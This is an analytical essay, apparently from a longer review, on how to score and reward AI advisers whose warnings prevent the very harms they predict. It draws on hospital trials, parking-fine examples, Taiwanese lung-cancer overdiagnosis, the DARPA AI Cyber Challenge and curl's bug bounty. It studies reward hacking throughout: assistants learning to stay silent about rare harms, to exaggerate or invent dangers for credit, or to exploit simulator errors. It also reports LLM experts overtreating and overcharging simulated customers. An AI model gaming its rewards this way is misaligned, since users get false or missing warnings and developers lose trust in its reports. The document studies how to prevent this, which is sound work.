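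A trial of a new alert is easier to defend because nobody yet knows whether the alert helps. Once a hospital knows the alert helps, leaving a patient out means withholding something useful. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that the alternatives can be worse, since a model that nobody can safely update becomes less accurate for every patient. They concede that this argument fails where leaving even one person without a score is unacceptable.

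Asking for volunteers respects people's choices but biases the results, because volunteers differ from everyone else. Choosing whole hospitals or districts at random lets each doctor treat all patients alike, but it makes the quality of care depend on where people live. It might also let a capable AI work out which places never receive its warnings.

For parking fines and late fees, consent and compensation seem sufficient. Refunding every fine that followed a hidden warning would cost the company about $4 per warning. Users should know about the draw in any case. Someone who relies on an assistant may take its silence to mean that the street is safe and stop reading the signs, so a held-back warning could leave them worse off than having no assistant. A refund can't make up for a heart attack, though, and the company's records would show that it knew the risk and withheld the warning.

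*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), which argues that answers about future risks ought to be self-negating, suggests a way to avoid withholding any warnings. The system predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, but the answer is erased only in the system's model of the world, and people always read the real one. The prediction is only as good as the system's knowledge of what happens when people aren't warned. If the system has learned from records in which people heeded nearly every warning, it has as little evidence of this as the archive of cracked dams provides.

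### Other advisers and missing results

Holding back a warning gives a proper measure of the risk only if people don't get the same warning from somewhere else. Armstrong and O'Rourke tell users never to ask a second oracle the same question after the first one's answer has been erased, because the first would then be predicting what happens after people hear the second one's answer. A single developer can enforce that rule, but competing companies might break it without noticing.

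Suppose a driver has one assistant on a phone and another in the car, and each hides 5% of its warnings by a separate random draw. When one is silent, the other still gives its warning 95% of the time. Each assistant's hidden cases therefore mostly show what happens to drivers whom the other has warned. If drivers respond to the stated risk as in the earlier example, both assistants settle on a report of about 47.5%. An assistant that held back no warnings and kept adjusting to recent fines would settle at 46.5%, so hiding warnings raises the report by only about one percentage point, even though some unwarned drivers are fined as a result. If the companies shared one draw, both assistants would fall silent together and an honest 80% would again score best.

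People can also use what they learned from earlier warnings in cases where the warning is withheld. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues point out that doctors may learn how a score behaves and apply that knowledge to patients who don't have one. Similarly, a driver who has received the same message every Tuesday for a month can probably predict the next one without receiving it.

The method also fails if the harm prevents anyone from recording it. Suppose an assistant gives each of 20 towns a 50% chance of a flood, all 20 warnings are hidden, and any town that floods loses its records. Ten towns flood and send no report. The other ten report that nothing happened, so the assistant wrongly learns that the risk was zero. The error is smaller when only some reports are lost. If half the users who suffer a harm never report back, but everyone else does, a risk of 80% looks like 67%.

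A developer can trace missing users and rebuild a town's records from elsewhere. Nobody can do that after a catastrophe that ends the scoring altogether, so a forecast of such a catastrophe can be scored only if it doesn't happen. Withholding a real warning of one would be unacceptable anyway, so trust in that warning would have to come from the adviser's record on smaller harms.

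## Does rewarding users' results instead of accuracy solve the problem?

An adviser is still rewarded for accuracy under better scoring rules or when warnings are held back. A results-based reward instead depends on how well things went for the user, including what the user spent on precautions, regardless of whether the prediction came true.

On the street where wardens would fine 80% of parked drivers, the average driver loses $12.50 if the assistant warns everyone and $80 if it says nothing. If the assistant's reward falls by a dollar for each dollar the driver loses, warning earns it $67.50 more than silence, whereas a reward for accuracy favoured silence. The new reward also favours clear wording. When the risk was 95%, the average driver loses about $86 with the vague warning and $23 with the specific one, even though the vague warning was right far more often.

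The record of a warned driver who paid $5 doesn't show whether the warden would have come, but rewarding results doesn't require knowing this for any particular driver. During training, the assistant sometimes warns and sometimes stays silent with drivers in the same position, and the silent cases turn out much worse on average. The comparison is fair because the choice of message is partly random. Like holding back warnings, this method therefore relies on some drivers going unwarned, although fewer do as the assistant learns to warn.

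Rewarding results gives the assistant no reason to report the true risk. If a report of r still persuades a fraction 0.9 × r of drivers to move, the average loss in dollars is 80 − 67.5r, and the assistant does best by telling everyone that a fine is certain. If the garage cost $60 and the true risk were 50%, it would do best by reporting 0%. Both reports steer the average driver to the cheaper choice, but they are useless to a driver who has an unusual reason to stay or go. A developer who wants the stated risks to be accurate would still have to score the accuracy of some forecasts that nobody saw.

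### Rare harms

Suppose a harm has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening and would cost the user $10,000. A $5 precaution always prevents it, and nine in ten users take the precaution when warned.

| | Parking fine | Rare harm |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss without a warning | $80 | $10 |
| Average loss with a warning | $12.50 | $5.50 |
| Average gain from warning | $67.50 | $4.50 |
| Cases needed with a warning, and again without | about 2 | about 22,000 |

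The last row shows how many cases it takes for the gain to equal two standard errors, a common minimum for telling a real difference from luck. The rare harm requires so many cases because almost every user loses nothing or $5, while a few lose $10,000. About 22 of 22,000 unwarned users suffer the harm, compared with about two of 22,000 warned users. Even with that many cases, the measured gain would fall short of two standard errors about half the time. With twice as many, it would reach that threshold about four times in five.

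*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with whatever happens afterwards. This is right on average but so noisy that the model needs a lot of experience to learn.

Some training methods would get the rare harm wrong however much experience they had. *RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) describes a popular one that compares a small group of attempts, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose eight simulated users face the same rare harm and four of them are warned. If nobody is harmed, the method scores silence at about +1 and a heeded warning at about −1. If an unwarned user loses $10,000, that attempt scores only about −2.6, because the loss also inflates the standard deviation. The loss is 2,000 times the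 cost of the precaution, but its penalty is less than three times the penalty for a heeded warning. Groups without harm outnumber the others by more than 200 to one, so the assistant would learn to stay silent. Leaving out the division avoids this but makes the updates very erratic.

Rewarding the final result also means judging all of the assistant's actions together. If it warns about the rent in good time and then sends the $300 to the wrong account, the low reward penalizes the warning as well as the mistake. Chakrabarti and Indurthi address this by estimating how likely the model would have been to take each action if it had been given the task's outcome. Actions that look more plausible in hindsight get more weight. This improved success rates on simulated household chores and online shopping, but it might work badly for self-defeating warnings. Given that the payment cleared, the model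 would probably rate "your rent will bounce" as a less plausible thing to have written. The researchers say their weights measure relevance, not causal contribution, and a safeguard in the method would at least stop it from penalizing the warning when the task ended well.

### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

Users' losses vary for many reasons unrelated to the assistant. A difference reward is meant to remove this noise by subtracting the result that would have occurred if the assistant had done nothing. For a warned driver, the reward is the estimated loss without a warning minus the actual loss.

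The estimate may be wrong, and how much that matters depends on how the developer rewards the assistant for staying silent. The developer could subtract the driver's actual loss from the same estimate whether or not the assistant gave a warning. Alternatively, the developer could set the reward for silence to zero, since an assistant that says nothing hasn't affected the driver's loss.

| Estimated loss without a warning | Reward for warning | Reward for silence, same estimate | Reward for silence, set to zero |
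|---|---|---|---|
| $80 (correct) | $67.50 | $0 | $0 |
| $40 | $27.50 | −$40 | $0 |
| $12.50 | $0 | −$67.50 | $0 |
| $8 | −$4.50 | −$72 | $0 |

Using the same estimate in every case cancels its error, so warning always beats silence by $67.50. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the general rule that a baseline which depends only on the situation doesn't bias what the model learns. If silence always earns zero, any error in the estimate changes the comparison by the same amount. The third row is the most worrying, because a developer would estimate $12.50 from the records of a street where the assistant already warns everyone. An assistant whose past warnings worked better would therefore get less credit for its next one.

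The estimate also mustn't depend on what the assistant does. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), which applies difference rewards to teams of language models, makes this a condition of its proof. If a developer used the assistant's stated risk as the baseline, the assistant would earn an extra dollar for each percentage point it exaggerated.

*Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) compares measured and estimated baselines on another task that consists of preventing harm. Eight simulated agents, which include hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, try to contain a fire on a grid. The simulator can replay any moment with the same random events, so it can measure exactly how much burning one agent's action prevented in that step. Another approach uses less computation by training a neural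 network on past fires to estimate each action's contribution.

| What each agent's reward depended on | Burn score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| The whole team's result | 26.6% |
| How many cells it treated at or beside the fire | 24.7% |
| The burning it prevented, measured by replay | 20.9% |
| Its contribution, estimated by a network | 27.0% |

The measured reward beat each of the others in all eight matched training runs, while the estimated reward did no better than sharing the team's result. Half of the policies trained on the estimates had stopped changing by the end, so bad estimates may not be the only cause of the estimated reward's poor performance. Three repairs didn't help.

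Moghaddasi then checked four of the networks against replays. The networks' predictions accounted for more than 90% of the variation in the team's results, but the credit the networks gave to single actions was 9 to 42 times too large. They also ranked the possible actions almost identically for a hand crew and an aircraft. A company could make the same mistake with an adviser, because a model that predicts users' losses accurately can still be badly wrong about how much a warning changed them, and testing its predictions wouldn't reveal the error.

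Replay is rarely available for advice, because a developer can restart a conversation but can't rerun what happens in the user's life afterward. Replay is possible with simulated users, and sharing the random events between runs can greatly reduce the variance of the credit. In one of Moghaddasi's tests, the variance was 934 times larger when the replays used different random events. But sharing them would help very little with the rare harm. The developer would still need about 18,000 matched pairs, because the harm is coming in only one pair per thousand.

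A developer could instead multiply the estimated risk by $10,000 rather than wait for the harm to occur. But the $5 precaution is worthwhile only if the risk is above 0.05%, so an estimate of 0.1% must be accurate to within a factor of two. Distinguishing the two risks requires data from about 16,000 unwarned users, so this method is little improvement.

### Ratings given after the outcome

Many results have no price, so a developer may prefer to ask users how things went. Liang and colleagues argue for asking after the outcome, when the chatbot can no longer raise its rating by making the customer too hopeful. Their raters see a simulated outcome. If the model that simulates it doesn't read the chatbot's messages, the simulation can still contain errors, but the chatbot's wording doesn't influence them. Liang and colleagues also prove that, under standard assumptions, the rating approaches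 the true value of the advice as the rater sees further ahead.

In each of their three settings (shopping, restaurants and online courses), a customer chooses among three options and has one firm requirement, such as a television that plays 3D films. The chatbot knows eight features of every option, and the customer has to ask about them. Buying an option that fails the requirement scores −1, and buying nothing scores 0. Buying the cheapest suitable option scores 1, and buying a more expensive suitable one scores less.

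They trained two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, on 10,000 comparisons per setting. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcome and chose the better of two conversations. In the human study, 200 people each shopped in one of ten scenarios with a version of Llama-3-8B. They rated the chatbot, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and then rated the chatbot again.

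| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated shoppers (Llama-2-7B): satisfaction, −1 to 1 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| Simulated shoppers: value of the choice, −1 to 1 | −0.71 | 0.18 |
| People: first rating, 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| People: rating after the outcome, 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| People: value of the choice, −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| People: regret rate (returning the purchase) | 64% | 23% |

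People liked both chatbots about equally until they found out what they had bought. The result also held when a weaker simulator, Llama-2-7B, simulated the outcomes itself. The value of simulated shoppers' choices was still positive, at 0.12.

This is good evidence that hindsight discourages false reassurance, but none of the tasks contains an averted disaster. The closest case is a customer whom the chatbot talks out of a bad purchase. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information before their second rating, so they never learned how the purchase would have turned out.

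In one published failure, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended a $950 model as the only suitable option, although another suitable one cost $770. The customer's purchase met the requirement, so the simulated outcome didn't reveal the omission. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the rater seeing only what happened with the chosen item. They also tested a version that shows the rater everything.

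A rater judging a warning to a driver has the same blind spot. Shown only a $5 garage receipt and a car without a ticket, the rater may regret the trip to the garage, but may well be grateful after seeing a second simulation in which the car stays put and the warden arrives. The proof about seeing further ahead doesn't cover this, because extending the first simulation still wouldn't show what would have happened if the driver hadn't moved the car.

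The training method might supply the second future by accident, because the rater compares two conversations. If one chatbot warns the user and the other doesn't, the user who wasn't warned is fined in 80% of comparisons. For the rare harm, however, silence would look better in almost every comparison. The rater records only which conversation was better, so the one case in a thousand that ends in a $10,000 loss counts no more than a case that saves $5. Telling the rater the estimated risk and the size of the loss would be safer than showing a single simulated future.

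This approach then depends on the simulator's accuracy. If the simulator learned from records in which people heeded most warnings, its second future will show too little harm. The chatbot can't change such errors, but training would still teach it to exploit them, for instance by warning constantly about burglary if the simulator overestimates the risk of burglary.

### Credit for dangers that were never there

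Counting every heeded warning followed by no harm as a success would teach an assistant to invent dangers. A developer might score warnings this way to avoid penalizing those that averted harm. Suppose nine in ten users heed the assistant. If it warns of an invented danger, it earns credit 90% of the time, because none of the users who heed it are harmed. If it warns of a real danger with a risk of 80% and a precaution that removes 80% of that risk, it earns credit only 75.6% of the time, because 16% of the users who heed it are harmed anyway.

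The same problem can arise when people are honest. In the mid-2000s, Taiwanese hospitals began to promote lung scans to women, although fewer than 5% of the country's women smoked. In *Association of Computed Tomographic Screening Promotion With Lung Cancer Overdiagnosis*, Gao, Wen and colleagues (2022) found that diagnoses of early-stage lung cancer rose from 2.3 to 14.4 per 100,000 women between 2004 and 2018. Late-stage cancers should have become rarer if the scans were catching dangerous tumours in time, but they rose from 18.7 to 19.3. Deaths fell only slightly, from 17 to 16.

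The researchers conclude that nearly all the extra diagnoses were overdiagnoses, meaning the tumours would never have hurt the patient. They estimate that between 7,000 and 12,000 women were affected. They couldn't measure who had been scanned, and they accept that screening may have helped a few women.

Yet the programme looked very successful by the usual measure, five-year survival after diagnosis, which rose from 18% to 40%, perhaps the highest in the world. Gao and colleagues explain how harmless tumours can do this. If 20 of 100 patients survive and doctors then diagnose 25 more people who were never in danger, survival rises from 20% to 36% (45 of 125), though nobody has lived any longer. The women who had surgery naturally believed it had saved them, and some celebrities among the survivors campaigned for more screening. So the more needless treatment a programme causes, the more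 popular it can become. Bulliard and Chiolero (2015) point out in *Screening and overdiagnosis* that doctors can rarely identify overdiagnosis in an individual, so patients usually can't find out whether their own treatment was needless.

Customers who keep track of their own results may not catch unnecessary advice either. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) reports an experiment in which copies of GPT-5.1 played experts and customers. Each customer had a small or a big problem, and only the expert knew which. An expensive treatment fixed both kinds, and a cheap one fixed only the small kind. Experts told to care only about fairness rarely under-treated anyone, but often sold the expensive treatment for a small problem. They did this more when they could build a reputation because customers could recognise them from earlier rounds.

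When the experts were given no goal, or were told to maximise their own earnings, they mostly gave the cheap treatment and charged for the expensive one. Customers did best by far when the experts were told to maximise the combined earnings of both sides, which is the instruction closest to a results-based reward, but those experts lost money on average. The instructions came in a prompt, so the experiment doesn't show what a model would learn from being rewarded this way.

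### Catching invented dangers

Penalizing the assistant for precautions can't repair the rule that rewards every quiet outcome, because any penalty large enough to stop false warnings also stops true ones. Suppose the assistant loses a fraction k of a point for each heeded warning. Warning of an invented danger then earns 0.9 − 0.9k points on average, and warning of a real one earns 0.756 − 0.9k. As k rises, the average reward for the true warning falls to zero at k = 0.84, while the false warning is still rewarded until k reaches 1.

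The charge does work when the reward depends on the user's losses. On a street without wardens, silence costs drivers nothing and a warning costs them $4.50 on average, so the assistant earns more reward by keeping quiet. But the charge has to cover the whole cost of the precaution. If using the garage also means a walk that the driver would pay $10 to avoid, and the reward counts only the $5 fee, the assistant will warn about a 10% risk. Drivers then lose an average of $4.50 from a warning that the reward counts as a $4.50 gain. In Taiwan the uncounted consequences were far more serious. Insurance claims for chest operations on women rose from about 800 a year to 8,000.

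Needless warnings can also do harm later. Warning about a 6% risk of a fine saves the average driver 90 cents. If a run of such warnings made drivers less trusting, so that only 50% heeded the next serious one instead of 90%, the average driver would lose $30 more, which would cancel the gain from 33 minor warnings. A reward calculated separately for each case would not reflect this loss.

A developer can also require evidence of the danger. Suppose a checker accepts 95% of real dangers and 10% of invented ones, and the assistant gets credit only for dangers the checker accepts. The real danger then earns credit 72% of the time and the invented one 9%. The checker doesn't have to be very good, since inventing dangers earns more credit only if the checker accepts more than about 80% of them.

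Software security is one of the few fields where this can be seen in practice, because crashing a program often proves that it has a flaw. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyses the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA in which seven AI systems searched for flaws and repaired them. A system earned points for an input that triggered a flaw and more for a working repair. The penalty for wrong submissions started small and rose with the share of submissions that were wrong. A system with half its submissions on a project wrong lost 6% of its points there, and one with 60% wrong lost 13%.

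Even this mild penalty moved one team from second place to third. Despite it, only 32% of the repairs that team submitted were valid, though most of the invalid ones came in bursts on a few projects, which looks more like a malfunction than a strategy. Three teams also submitted some repairs for flaws they couldn't trigger, because some flaws are easy to spot but hard to prove. An adviser that had to prove every danger would neglect dangers of that kind.

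Evidence offers less protection when it takes time to check. Until January 2026, the volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used program for transferring data, paid outsiders for reporting security flaws. According to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, they stopped because the payments gave people "too strong incentives" to make up problems. *curl bug-bounty stats*, an undated post on the project, says that invalid reports already lowered the sender's reputation score, which mildly deterred them but also led some senders to argue for a verdict that carried no penalty.

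By April the junk reports had stopped. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) puts the share of reports that revealed a real vulnerability at 15% to 16%, at least as high as before the junk reports began. It also found that there were twice as many reports as in 2025 and that nearly all of them involved AI. It is unclear how much ending the payments contributed, because the reporters' AI tools were also improving and other projects saw the same change.

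Comparison groups are the most general safeguard, because they work without an estimate of how burdensome the precaution is or proof that the danger was real. Gao and colleagues revealed the harmless tumours by counting late-stage cancers and deaths among all Taiwanese women, not just those with a diagnosis. An assistant can create a similar comparison by randomly withholding a few warnings, and very few are needed if the danger is common. Suppose an assistant says that 80% of drivers will get a fine, and three drivers chosen at random are not warned. If the claim is true, the chance that all three will escape a fine is less than 1%.

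An invented danger is much harder to expose if it is supposed to be rare. To test a claimed risk of one in a thousand, a developer would have to leave about 3,000 users unwarned to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmed if the danger were real. In that case, about three of those users would lose $10,000.
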